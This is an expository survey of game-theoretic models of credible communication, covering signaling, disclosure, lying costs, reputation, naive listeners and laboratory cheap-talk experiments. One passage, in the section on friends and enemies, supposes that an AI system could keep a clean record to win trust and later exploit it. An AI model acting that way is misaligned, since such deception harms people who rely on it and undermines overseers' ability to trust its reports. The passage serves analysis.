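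Describing a product's qualities separately may not help a seller persuade. He can credibly say that a car is comfortable but uses a lot of fuel. However, if he knows how the buyer weighs comfort against fuel, he will always prefer the description that makes her value the car most, so in equilibrium no description can change her overall valuation. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's sellers gain by stressing one quality of a single product, but only because different buyers value different qualities.

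When there is a single yes-or-no question and the speaker always wants a yes, Lipnowski and Ravid's result matches the car seller example, and neither side does better than if nobody had spoken. A seller with one car has nothing to compare it with, but if he had a second car with the same even odds of being good, saying "this is the better one" would raise the chance that the car he pointed to was good to 75%, above the 60% the buyer needs.

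## What makes a claim believable when words are not enough?

The seller with one car cannot convince the buyer with words alone, but he can offer to pay for repairs. Suppose he earns 500 from a sale, and a year's warranty would cost him about 100 on a good car and 800 on a bad one. If the buyer only accepts cars with a warranty, the seller gains about 400 by offering one on a good car but loses about 300 on a bad one. He therefore offers it only if the car is good, so the buyer can rely on the warranty even though she knows he wants to sell either way.

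If his commission rose to 1,000, he would gain 200 by offering the warranty on a bad car too, so she could learn nothing about the car from the warranty. How much she can trust a costly act therefore depends on how much a liar would gain from it.

### Schooling as a signal

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, gave the idea of costly signals its standard form. In this model, an employer cannot see how productive an applicant is. Able workers are worth 2 to her and the others are worth 1. Schooling teaches nothing useful, but e units of it cost an able worker e/2 and other workers e, counting effort and time as well as money.

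Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of schooling, e*, and 1 to everyone else. Workers then have no reason to choose any amount except zero or e*. Either type of worker gets 1 without schooling. With e*, a less able worker gets 2 − e*, so he skips it if e* is above 1, while an able worker gets 2 − e*/2, so he studies if e* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. At e* = 1.5, an able worker nets 1.25 by studying, while a less able one would net 0.5. The employer's belief that only able workers reach e* proves correct, so she has no reason to change it.

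An employer learns no more from an education requirement of 1.9 than from one of 1.1, and the higher requirement only makes able workers spend more. Signaling can leave every worker worse off. If half the workers are able and nobody studies, they all earn the average, 1.5. With a requirement between 1 and 2, the less able earn 1 and the able net less than 1.5 after the cost of studying. Able workers can gain when they are rare. If only one worker in five is able, the average wage is 1.2, and the able do better with any requirement between 1 and 1.6 than with none.

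If schooling cost able and less able workers the same, any requirement that attracted the first group would also attract the second, so a degree could not reveal ability. The requirement might still persist. Suppose half the workers are able and the employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of schooling is not. Everyone then gets 0.4 units to earn 1.5 instead of 1, and the employer learns nothing about who is able. Spence concludes that a job can have a stable entry requirement that serves no purpose.

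The usual lesson, that a signal informs only if it costs liars more than truth-tellers, holds in Spence's model because being believed is worth the same to everyone there. When being believed is worth more to some speakers than to others, a cost that is equal for all of them can also separate them. Kartik cites a result of this kind by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks about speakers who can visibly burn money.

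Suppose the roofer who wants the owner to spend $1,200 too much (b = 0.12) makes a public donation that rises with the figure he names, so that naming t′ costs him 2bt′ in the units of his loss. If the owner believes him and the true figure is t, his total loss is (t′ − t − b)² + 2bt′. This is smallest when t′ = t, because the donation then exactly cancels the gain from going a little higher. The owner learns the true figure, but the roofer's expected loss is 0.134, compared with 0.098 if she ignored him, so he would rather not have this way of proving his honesty.

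### When an unexpected act should convince

Spence's model allows many equilibria because the employer can believe anything about a worker whose level of schooling she did not expect. In 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a limit on such beliefs, the intuitive criterion. Under this criterion, a listener who sees an unexpected act should rule out every type of speaker who would have been worse off for doing it, even if she had drawn the conclusion most favorable to that speaker.

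Suppose the employer requires 1.8 units of schooling and a worker has only 1.1. If he were less able, then even if the employer believed he was able and paid him 2, he would net 0.9, less than the 1 he could get without schooling. An able worker paid 2 would net 1.45, more than the 1.1 he gets by meeting the requirement. The employer should therefore conclude that this worker is able and pay him 2, so able workers have no reason to get 1.8 units. The same argument rules out every requirement above 1, the level at which less able workers are indifferent between meeting the requirement and getting no schooling.

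It also rules out equilibria in which everyone behaves alike. If half the workers are able and nobody studies, a worker with 0.75 units of education must be able, since a less able worker would net at most 1.25 with that education and gets 1.5 without it.

This last step can be hard to accept. If 99 workers in 100 are able, all 100 earn 1.99 without schooling. But an able worker can set himself apart with 0.015 units of schooling, so the criterion leaves only the equilibrium that requires 1 unit, where the able net 1.5 and the rest get 1. Everyone is worse off, just to identify one worker in 100. The criterion is more convincing as a test of whether a single act should persuade a listener than as a forecast of where a market will settle.

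### Evidence, and why silence counts as bad news

Verifiable evidence, such as a laboratory's test result, can push a seller to reveal even what he would rather hide. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and every seller can prove his product's quality for free.

If all sellers kept quiet, buyers would pay 50. Sellers with a quality above 50 would then do better by showing their results. Buyers would realize that the remaining silent sellers have qualities between 0 and 50, and would pay only 25 for a product without a result. Sellers above 25 would then show their results, and the price of a product without one would fall to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on. After seven rounds, only sellers with a quality below 0.8 would still be silent. Buyers and sellers can work through these steps in advance, so the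 theory predicts nearly complete disclosure from the start.

Economists call this unravelling and trace it to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Vagueness doesn't help the seller either. In Kartik's version, if the seller proves only that the quality is at least 40, buyers assume it is 40, because a seller with anything better would have proved it.

This seller has the same motive as the car seller, whose words were worthless. But because this seller can show evidence, buyers can easily interpret his silence: they know his motive, so they know which facts he would want to hide. If they did not know what he wanted them to believe, they could not tell what a missing result meant.

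Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, proves that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome under three conditions. The speaker can prove any true statement, the speaker always prefers that the listener take a higher action, and the listener gains less from each further increase in that action. When evidence is too coarse to meet the first condition, cheap talk can partly make up for the missing proof.

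In one of Wu's examples, a job applicant has a 50% chance of being unskilled, a 25% chance of being a financial analyst and a 25% chance of being an accountant. A degree proves that he is skilled but doesn't show in which field. He gets a payoff of 2 from a finance job, 1 from an accounting job and 0 from rejection, while the firm gains 1 from a good match and loses 2 from a bad one. If he only shows the degree, he is equally likely to be an analyst or an accountant, so the firm expects to lose 0.5 by hiring him into either department and rejects him. If he only names a department, the firm rejects him because an unskilled applicant would say the same thing.

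A degree and a request for a particular job can together get a skilled applicant hired. An analyst shows the degree and asks for finance. An accountant shows it and asks for finance half the time and accounting the other half. When the firm sees a degree and a request for finance, it puts the chance that the applicant is an analyst at two in three. This makes it indifferent between hiring and rejecting him, and it hires him half the time. It always accepts a request for accounting. Both requests give a skilled applicant an expected payoff of 1, so he has no reason to deviate. The degree excludes unskilled applicants, and the remaining applicants' conflict with the firm is small enough for their requests to be informative.

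### Where unravelling stops

The argument depends on buyers being sure that a silent seller has something to hide. Ronald Dye's 1985 model is the standard source on sellers who may have no evidence. Suppose half of all sellers have no test result, regardless of quality, and buyers can't tell them apart from sellers who are hiding one.

Buyers then pay about 41 for an unproven product, and sellers with results below 41 hide them. Out of 100 sellers, 50 have no result, and their products are worth 50 on average. About 21 more hide a result, and their products are worth about 21 on average. The average across all 71 is about 41, which matches the price, so nobody gains by acting differently. In Wu's summary of this branch of the literature, speakers reveal good news and conceal bad news.

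Even a small doubt about whether a seller has a result to disclose stops the unravelling well short of the bottom. If one seller in ten has no result, sellers whose results show a quality below 24 stay silent. If one in a hundred has none, the cutoff is 9. In general, if a fraction m of sellers have no result, the cutoff is 100√m / (1 + √m). Sellers who have no result receive lower prices because buyers suspect they are hiding a bad one. Their products average 50, but buyers pay them 41 when half of sellers have no result and only 9 when one in a hundred has none.

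Proving a claim can also cost money, as in Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model of costly disclosure. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the inspection that convinces buyers costs the seller 10. A seller with a quality of 20 nets 10 by paying for it. If everyone below 20 stays silent, the average quality among silent sellers is 10, so he earns the same either way, and sellers above 20 pay for the inspection. The cutoff is twice the fee, so at a fee of 50 or more no seller pays. An unproven product is usually poor, but buyers have no reason to suspect that its seller is hiding something terrible.

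### Listeners who are not suspicious enough

Unravelling also requires buyers to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple experimental game where some players held private information and could choose to disclose it to others, who then acted. The experimenters also collected the players' beliefs, so they could check whether players who stayed silent expected to profit from it.

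Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so the unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted consistently with their stated beliefs, but without repeated feedback, many held beliefs that were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information.

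The quality example shows why such a mistake lasts. Suppose buyers pay 40 for an unproven product because they think silence is only mildly bad news. Sellers whose products are worth less than 40 then stay silent, and those products are worth 20 on average, so buyers overpay by 20. At any price above zero, the unproven products are worth half the price on average. Buyers keep overpaying if they don't regularly learn the true quality afterwards. If they did, they would lower their price to 20, then to 10, and the unravelling would resume.

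A speaker with bad news can therefore benefit even when listeners know his motive, as long as they underestimate how selective he is. The experiment showed this in a game with simple rules, where missing information was presumably easier to notice than usual. Shoppers and newspaper readers may not even know that a test exists. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that governments should help customers interpret silence.

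### Claims that are costly to inflate

Kartik's model of lying costs covers situations between cheap talk and perfect proof. In its standard case, a false claim lowers the speaker's payoff by k times the square of its distance from the truth.

A greedier roofer wants the owner to spend $3,000 too much, on a scale where no roof needs more than $10,000 of work. His bias is therefore 0.3, which is above the threshold of 1/4, so she would learn nothing from his words alone. Solving Kartik's equations for this bias gives the following results.

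| Lying cost k | Roofs whose true cost the owner learns | What she spends on all the others | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | none | $5,000 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | those needing less than $2,400 | $6,200 | 0.036 |
| 1.2 | those needing less than $6,500 | $8,300 | 0.004 |

At k = 0.3, misstating the figure by a given amount hurts the roofer 0.3 times as much as the owner's spending being off from his preferred level by the same amount. If a roof needs $1,000 of work, he says it needs about $4,800. The owner adjusts for the exaggeration and spends $1,000. If he had told the truth, she would have spent about $50. He wastes effort on exaggerating even though she isn't misled, much as able workers in Spence's model waste effort on schooling.

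Earlier, subtracting a fixed amount from the roofer's figure failed because he would add more. Now each further exaggeration costs him more than the last, so he stops at a point the owner can predict. This works until claims reach the $10,000 maximum. A roofer whose roof needs $2,400 of work already says $7,900, and those with worse roofs all say $10,000, so the owner can't tell those roofs apart. Kartik proves that some roofers with different roofs will still make the same maximum claim however high the lying cost is, because that claim is also the truth for the worst roof.

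Lying costs also affect whether the owner should ask for advice or let the roofer decide. With the original bias of $1,200, her loss is b², or 0.014, if she lets him spend what he likes, and 0.035 if she listens to his two vague words and decides for herself. As Kartik reports, Wouter Dessein proved that delegation beats cheap talk whenever the bias is small enough. But Kartik calculates that in the standard case, once k reaches 1/4, the owner does better by listening and deciding for herself, whatever the size of the bias.

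### Formal reports combined with free talk

Speakers often file a formal report and then talk about it. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) gives the example of a sales agent who must submit a forecast backed by figures and can add a casual remark when he hands it in. If misreporting costs very little, all speakers can end up filing the same extreme report, which conveys nothing, while the remark still conveys as much as cheap talk can. An outsider who studied only the formal reports would wrongly conclude that the agent and his manager were communicating badly.

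Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, compares three arrangements. In the first, the speaker can only talk, at no cost. In the second, he submits a number and bears a cost for moving it away from a private standard, such as a financial analyst's own valuation model. In the third, he does both, as when an analyst gives a price target along with a "buy" or "hold" recommendation. The listener never sees the private standard, which may differ from the truth. In the third arrangement, the speaker has to choose the recommendation before he learns exactly what his standard implies.

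When the speaker's and listener's interests are nearly the same, both do best with free talk alone, second best with talk and a number together, and worst with the number alone. A number tied to a private standard carries that standard's errors even when the speaker has no wish to mislead. Free talk becomes almost exact as the speaker's bias shrinks and the categories used in the talk narrow.

Adding a number to free talk leaves the listener worse off. The number adds little information inside a narrow category, and it makes the higher category more attractive to a speaker at the boundary between two categories, so the categories must become wider to keep him honest. Bertomeu shows that the loss from wider categories exceeds the gain from the number. In his numerical example, however, the combination increases the listener's loss by only about 1%, so the result is a weak argument for abolishing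 formal reports among people who trust each other.

The ranking changes at a moderate bias. In one case Bertomeu examines, the bias is half the standard deviation of the state (the typical distance of the truth from its average). Free talk can then separate the state into only two categories, the number adds information within each, and both parties do better with the two channels combined than with either alone. At a large bias, free talk conveys nothing, so adding it to the number can't help.

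Bertomeu finds that, in a version of the model with bell-shaped uncertainty and squared losses, the size of the speaker's bias does not affect how much the listener learns from the number alone. The listener expects a constant exaggeration and subtracts it. Even a bias that would make free talk uninformative therefore does her no harm here. It harms the speaker, who has to keep exaggerating to avoid being underestimated.

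Bertomeu also finds that the listener can learn almost everything as the cost of misreporting approaches zero, although at exactly zero the model becomes cheap talk again. By contrast, the owner learned nothing from the roofers when the lying cost was small, because there was a highest possible claim and every roofer made it. Bertomeu's speakers have no such ceiling, so as the cost falls they spread their reports over an ever wider range, until the errors in their private standards are tiny by comparison. The speaker's total cost does not shrink to zero, because he exaggerates more as the cost of each step falls. The result also depends on assumptions about which equilibrium people reach, and few real reporting scales are unlimited.

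## What if the listener does not know the speaker's aims?

So far, every listener has known the speaker's aims. Often, though, a listener can only guess at those aims and has to learn about them from the speaker's behavior.

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) analyzed a listener who does not know whether the speaker is a friend, who shares her aims and tells her the truth, or an enemy, who has the opposite aims. They deal with each other repeatedly, so an enemy can tell the truth while little is at stake and lie when a lot is.

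### A friend or an enemy

Suppose an investor gets tips from a new contact about whether a share will rise or fall. Both are equally likely, and the contact always knows which will happen. She wins her stake if she bets the right way and loses it otherwise, and an enemy gains whatever she loses. She is 90% sure that the contact is a friend. Even if every enemy would lie to her, a tip has a 90% chance of being right, and she can expect to gain by following tips as long as she is more than 50% sure that he is a friend.

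Suppose there are ten bets of $100, followed by one of $10,000. If an enemy lies about a small bet, he gains $100, but she finds him out because a friend never gives a wrong tip. If he tells the truth ten times, he loses $1,000 and can then gain $10,000 by lying about the last bet. So he tells the truth ten times, and her belief after ten correct tips is

(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9.

The listener has learned nothing about the speaker's motives, because an enemy would have had the same clean record as a friend. She is still right to follow the last tip, which earns her $8,000 on average, although she loses $10,000 one time in ten.

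After that loss, she knows that he is an enemy, so his tips convey nothing and no longer influence her. She can't profit by doing the opposite of what he says, because he would then start telling the truth.

The record would have been stronger evidence of friendship if an enemy had been tempted to lie earlier. Suppose only one $100 bet comes before the last one. An enemy who tells the truth about it loses $100 instead of gaining $100, a difference of $200, so he tells the truth only if the last bet is worth more than that to him. If it is worth less, he lies about the first bet, so a correct first tip proves that the contact is a friend.

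Enemies may also lie only some of the time. If they tell the truth about the first bet half the time and the tip proves correct, her belief rises to

(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.947,

or about 95%. Enemies have a reason to behave this way if a 90% reputation is not enough for the last bet. Suppose a wrong tip there would cost her 18 times what a right one would earn, so she needs to be 18/19, or 94.7%, sure of him. If enemies always told the truth about the first bet, she would stay at 90% and decline the last one, so they would have done better to lie. If they always lied, a correct tip would prove friendship and she would accept, so they would have done better to tell the truth. In equilibrium, they tell the truth half the time, and after a correct tip she accepts the last bet just often enough to keep them indifferent.

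For the same reason, a speaker can get someone who distrusts him to listen. An investor who is only 30% sure that her contact is a friend would ignore a single tip. But if a bet at least twice as large follows, an enemy has a reason to tell the truth about the first bet three times in seven. The first tip is then right 60% of the time, so it is worth following, and if it proves correct, her belief rises to 50%. Each additional bet halves the belief she needs at the start, provided that every bet is worth at least twice the one before. With ten bets, she would follow the first tip even if the chance that her contact is a friend were just over one in a thousand, although that tip would be barely better than a coin toss.

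Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, had already studied the effects of a small doubt about a player's aims in a different setting, where a chain store faces a series of possible rivals. If the rivals suspect even slightly that the store enjoys price wars, it has a reason to fight the early entrants to maintain that suspicion.

Pavesi and Scotti (2019), in *Good Lies*, consider experts whose ability and motives the listener does not know. If all experts tell the truth, she learns how able they are but nothing about their bias. If some of them lie, she gets worse advice now but may learn whom to replace. She can be better off overall if biased experts tell most of the lies.

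A clean record is therefore weak evidence that someone is trustworthy if they expect a larger gain later, whether they are a person or an AI system able to maintain such a record. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe early trust-building followed by exploitation as the typical pattern in models of this kind. They study a related case in which a spy delays acting on secret information so that the target thinks the spy has none and acts more openly.

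### Honest mistakes as cover

In this example, one lie destroys the enemy's credibility only because friends are never wrong. *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to speakers whose private information is imperfect.

Suppose an honest contact is right three times in four, and an enemy reverses every tip, so he is right one time in four. After a wrong tip, the investor's belief falls from 90% to

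(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.75.

An enemy can do better by reversing only half of his tips, so that he is right half the time. One right tip and one wrong tip then lower the listener's belief that he is honest only from 90% to 87%, and it takes about fifteen tips, about half of them right, to lower it to 50%. Honest contacts who make the same mistakes lose just as much of her trust.

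Benabou and Laroque find that insiders can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out. They conclude that when truthfulness is hard to verify, keeping prices informative may require restricting insiders' trading.

### Honest speakers who shade the truth

The friend in Sobel's model always tells the truth, but Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows that a friend may have a reason to lie even if he cares only that the listener decides well.

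Suppose an inspector tells a homeowner to replace her roof or leave it, and his judgment is right three times in four. Some inspectors take a secret commission from roofers and always recommend replacement. She starts out 50% sure that this inspector is honest and later learns whether the roof needed replacing. Morris's formulas give her updated belief that he is honest.

| Inspector's advice | What she later learns | Her belief that he is honest |
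|---|---|---|
| "Leave it" | either | 100% |
| "Replace it" | the roof needed replacing | 43% |
| "Replace it" | the roof was sound | 20% |

An honest inspector who correctly tells a homeowner to replace her roof loses credibility, because a dishonest inspector would say the same. Telling her to leave the roof alone proves his honesty, even if it then collapses. If he expects to advise her again, he has a reason to tell her to leave a bad roof alone so that she will listen next time.

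In this example, an honest inspector tells the truth unless the next decision matters about 12 times as much as the present one. If the listener starts out 90% sure that he is honest, the threshold rises to about 84 times. The temptation to lie is therefore weak for a trusted adviser and stronger for one already under suspicion.

Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough, advice on the earlier one conveys no information. As honest inspectors say "leave it" more often, the owner gives that advice less weight, so giving it falsely does less harm and becomes more tempting. Inspectors on commission also have less reason to say "replace it", because it makes them look worse and the owner no longer believes it. Eventually all inspectors give the same advice. Honest speakers who are more eager to set themselves apart can therefore end up less able to do so, unlike Spence's able workers,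 whose schooling had a fixed cost.

Morris illustrates this with a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and discount her advice on other questions. She therefore recommends affirmative action, and the policy maker does not learn what she concluded.

Concern for reputation also has benefits. A biased adviser who wants influence later will sometimes give honest advice now, and the listener learns something about whom to trust. In one of Morris's examples, the biased adviser cares ten times as much about the second decision as the first. He lies most of the time when his reputation is very high or very low, because one more statement would barely change it, and is honest more often when it is in between. Morris finds that concern for reputation can leave the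 listener better or worse off overall.

The problem arises because the listener knows which way a biased adviser would lean. The enemy in Sobel's model wants whichever answer is wrong, so no answer is suspicious in itself and a friend can always safely tell the truth. The problem is also smaller if advisers never make honest mistakes, because a single wrong statement can then reveal an adviser's bias. Even biased advisers may then tell the truth if they care enough about the later decision.

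### Analysts whose bias is uncertain

Uncertainty about a speaker's motives also changes what the speaker can convey in a single conversation. In 2003, John Morgan and Phillip Stocken studied stock analysts who may have a conflict of interest. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, summarize the result: an equilibrium exists in which analysts communicate low values exactly and high values only as ranges. Reports of low values are credible because a biased analyst does not want to imitate an honest one who is reporting bad news.

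As a simple case, suppose biased analysts always want the highest price possible, half of all analysts are honest, and a share is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100. In equilibrium, honest analysts report any value below about $59 exactly and say "buy" above it, while biased analysts always say "buy". Out of 100 analysts, the 50 biased ones say "buy" for shares worth $50 on average, and about 21 honest ones say "buy" for shares worth about $79 on average. Those 71 shares are worth about $59 on average, so investors pay about that much when they hear "buy".

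Investors aren't fooled on average, but an honest analyst with a share worth $90 can't persuade them to pay more than $59. If nine analysts in ten were honest, investors would pay up to $76.

### When disclosure makes the listener worse off

Suppose a law now forces analysts to reveal whether they are biased. Investors can believe the unbiased ones about every value and ignore the rest, which reduces their expected loss by about 27%.

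Suppose a homeowner's inspector secretly works for either a roofer or an insurer, with equal odds. The roofer's inspector wants her to spend $3,000 more than the roof needs, and the insurer's wants her to spend $3,000 less. The right amount is again anywhere from $0 to $10,000. If she knew his employer, either bias would be too large for his words to tell her anything, and her expected loss would be 0.083.

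If she doesn't know who employs the inspector, he can usefully say "low" or "high". The roofer's inspector says "low" when the roof needs less than $2,000, and the insurer's inspector says it when the roof needs less than $8,000. Roofs called "low" need $3,400 on average, so she spends that when she hears "low", and she spends $6,600 when she hears "high". If the roof needs $1,000, the roofer's inspector wants her to spend $4,000, so he prefers "low" because $3,400 is closer to that than $6,600 is. Her expected loss is 0.058, about 31% less than if she knew whom he worked for. The inspector also does better on average.

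Disclosure helps the investors because it identifies analysts whom they can fully believe. It hurts the homeowner because she can't believe the inspector once she knows his employer, whichever it is. While she is unsure, she hears many "lows" from the insurer's man about expensive roofs, so she doesn't cut her spending too sharply when she hears "low". The roofer's man is therefore willing to say "low" when it is true. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) explains more generally that uncertainty about the bias can let more information through because the listener reacts less strongly to each message.

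Ming Li and Kristóf Madarász showed in 2008 that requiring speakers to disclose their biases can leave both speaker and listener worse off. The result assumes that listeners know which biases are possible and how likely each one is, and that they adjust correctly, so it does not show how disclosure affects real clients.

Moreno de Barreda shows that a listener can also lose by doing her own research, even when she knows the speaker's bias. Suppose an owner's roof is equally likely to need $0, $5,000 or $10,000 of work, and the roofer wants her to spend $3,333 too much. If she has no other information, he admits when the roof needs no work, because a lie would make her spend $7,500, which is further from what he wants than nothing. If she can do a rough check that is right 70% of the time, he lies when the roof needs no work, because her check will usually lead her to spend only $5,000, which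 is closer to what he wants. Her expected loss rises from 0.042 to 0.071, because the information she loses from him would have helped her more than her check does.

### Listeners who take messages at face value

Listeners may also fail to consider the speaker's motives at all. Ottaviani and Squintani extend Crawford and Sobel's model to include naive listeners, who assume that the speaker always reports truthfully.

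Suppose the roofer with the $1,200 bias knows that half of all owners are naive but can't tell which. In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Squintani construct, he overstates the cost by b/α, where b is his bias and α is the share of naive owners, so he adds $2,400. Naive owners overspend by that amount, while sophisticated owners subtract it and spend exactly what the roof needs.

He stops at $2,400 because naive owners then spend $1,200 more than he wants and sophisticated owners $1,200 less. Another dollar would move sophisticated owners closer to his ideal and naive owners further from it by the same amount. Naive owners therefore limit his exaggeration, as lying costs did in Kartik's model. The fewer of them there are, the more he exaggerates before their overspending outweighs what he gains from the rest. If only a quarter of owners were naive, he would add $4,800, so a naive owner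 does worse when more of the other owners are sophisticated.

As in Kartik's model, the scheme breaks down near the top of the range. When half the owners are naive, sophisticated owners learn the exact cost of any roof that needs less than about $7,100 of work. The roofer claims that all the others need $10,000 of work.

| Share of owners who are naive | Expected loss of a naive owner | Expected loss of a sophisticated owner |
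|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.035 |
| Half | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| All | 0.013 | – |

Teaching every naive owner to be suspicious would reduce their expected loss from 0.049 to 0.035 but raise everyone else's from 0.002 to 0.035, leaving the average owner worse off. If all owners were naive, they would even do better than if all were sophisticated, because the roofer would add only $1,200 and they would still respond to the condition of the roof.

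These figures hold only if the roofer knows how common naive owners are, and other equilibria are possible. If few listeners are naive, Crawford and Sobel's partitions can survive, though Ottaviani and Squintani note that this requires sophisticated listeners to interpret some unexpected messages implausibly. For example, if a speaker says a little less than he was supposed to, these listeners would have to conclude that he meant more.

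Ottaviani and Squintani suggest that it may be better to cut the ties between experts and interest groups than to warn the public about those ties. In their model, reducing the experts' bias makes communication more precise, while educating naive listeners makes it less precise.

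## Do people discount biased speakers as the theory predicts?

Listeners in the theory either adjust exactly for the speaker's bias or, like Ottaviani and Squintani's naive owners, don't adjust at all. To find out what real people do, economists pay volunteers to play Crawford and Sobel's game in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the bias and knows the state the speaker saw.

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji ran the first such test in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (1995). The state and the action were whole numbers from 1 to 4, and the speaker could name one number or a range of neighboring ones. Four speakers and four listeners met in random pairs over twelve rounds. As the bias grew, messages became less informative. Actions matched the state less often, though the difference was clear only between widely separated biases.

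The design had a weakness. A listener who learns nothing is equally happy to choose 2 or 3. If she breaks the tie by following what she hears, half the time she acts exactly as she would if she trusted the speaker completely.

### Four levels of bias

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, avoided this problem. In their game the state is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, with equal probability, and the listener chooses a whole number from 1 to 9. She earns 110 − 10 × m^1.4 points, where m is the distance between her number and the state. The speaker earns points by the same formula, except that m is the distance between the listener's number and his target, which is d above the state.

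The players were mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. Average earnings ranged from about $10 to $32 a session, plus $5 for showing up. Both players saw d and tables of each player's possible earnings on their screens. Nobody had the same partner twice, so reputation could not affect their choices.

Because the states are two apart, a speaker with a small bias still does better to tell the truth. At d = 0.5, reporting a 5 as a 7 gets him an action 1.5 above his target instead of 0.5 below it. At d = 1.2, an equilibrium can at best separate 1 and 3, as a group, from the higher states, and at d = 2 it can only separate 1 from the rest. At d = 4, the only equilibrium outcome is babbling, and the listener should choose 5 whatever she hears.

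The table compares how people played with the most informative equilibrium. The first two measures are correlations, where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one.

| Bias d | Messages with states: predicted, actual | Actions with messages: predicted, actual | Listener's average points: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.92 | 1, 0.97 | 110, 102 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 95, 94 |
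| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 87, 84 |
| 4 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 72, 66 |

As the theory predicts, messages carried less information as the bias grew, and listeners relied on them less. But once the bias reached d = 1.2, speakers revealed more than any equilibrium allows and listeners trusted them more, which experimenters call overcommunication. In *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) report that 25 years of experiments support the prediction about growing bias but give little or no support to the equilibrium itself.

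The extra honesty did not always lead to better decisions. At d = 2, the correlation between actions and states was 0.62, below the predicted 0.71, because speakers and listeners often misjudged each other.

### How much exaggeration listeners removed

Cai and Wang's 580 rounds at d = 4 show how well people discount a speaker whose large bias they know.

| Message | Times sent | Average state when sent | Listeners' average action |
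|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

The average message was 7.2, the average state 4.9 and the average action 5.6, so listeners corrected for about 70% of the exaggeration. Speakers shifted the average action by 0.6, about a sixth of the 4 points they wanted, whereas in equilibrium they could not have shifted it.

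As a result, the average listener earned 66 points, when she would have earned 72 by ignoring the messages and choosing 5 every time. Speakers earned 37, more than the 29 they would have earned in equilibrium. Yet the messages contained useful information. In the longest session, a listener who responded optimally to what speakers actually said would have earned 77 points, while one who took every message literally would have earned 58.

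At d = 2, listeners who heard the messages earned 84, while choosing 5 every time would still have earned 72. A moderately biased adviser thus helped even people who discounted him imperfectly.

Buyers have made a similar mistake in a laboratory market. In a 2017 survey of these experiments, Blume, Lai and Lim describe one by Robert Forsythe, Russell Lundholm and Thomas Rietz in which sellers knew the quality of an asset and buyers did not. In theory, the sellers' claims should have had no effect and trade should have collapsed. Instead, buyers believed overoptimistic claims and often bid more than the asset was worth, which was the main reason trade increased.

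### Honesty or shallow reasoning?

People may overcommunicate because they dislike lying. According to Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg's *Deception* (2013), people in the experiments in Gneezy's *Deception* (2005) deceived mainly when they gained a lot by it or the other person lost little. A fixed aversion to lying does not fit this pattern, because the other person's loss would then make no difference. Battigalli and colleagues explain the pattern by guilt, which grows with the harm done.

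In Cai and Wang's game, a speaker who always told the truth at d = 4 could expect 23 points, while one who responded optimally to the actual listeners could expect 50. Only two of the 32 players in the longest session were consistently truthful, and both believed most of what they heard as listeners. Someone who understood the game but told the truth on principle would presumably have been more suspicious of others, so these two may not have thought about the incentives, though two people are not much evidence.

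In the experiments in *Can there be a market for cheap-talk information*, some subjects gave poor information even when doing so did not raise their pay, and the market for information collapsed. These subjects tended to show envious traits in another game.

A second explanation, used in level-k models, is that people reason only a few steps ahead. At level 0, a speaker tells the truth and a listener believes him. A level-1 speaker expects to be believed, so at d = 4 he adds 4 to the state, saying "5" when it is 1, "7" when it is 3, and "9" when it is higher. A level-1 listener expects this and corrects for it. A level-2 speaker expects the correction and says "9" whatever the state, so a level-2 listener ignores him and chooses 5.

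Cai and Wang assigned a player to a type if more than 60% of the player's choices were within 1 of what that type would choose. Of the 32 speakers, two were level 0, eight were level 1, ten were level 2, and four replied best to the listeners' actual behavior. When the same people were listeners, three were level 0, three were level 1, eleven were level 2, and nine replied best to the speakers' actual behavior. The rest fitted no type.

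This explains why, in the table, speakers who said "5" had seen lower states on average than those who said "3". Of the 80 speakers who said "5", 35 had seen a 1 and had apparently just added 4. Their lies were predictable enough that a listener who thought one step further could learn a good deal from them.

The classification isn't conclusive, because Cai and Wang also fitted a model in which players have correct beliefs but make random mistakes, more often when a mistake lowers their payoff less, and it reproduced the correlations fairly well too. They found little sign that listeners were deferring to an expert, since overcommunication persisted when the computer replaced 10% of the speakers' observations with a random number.

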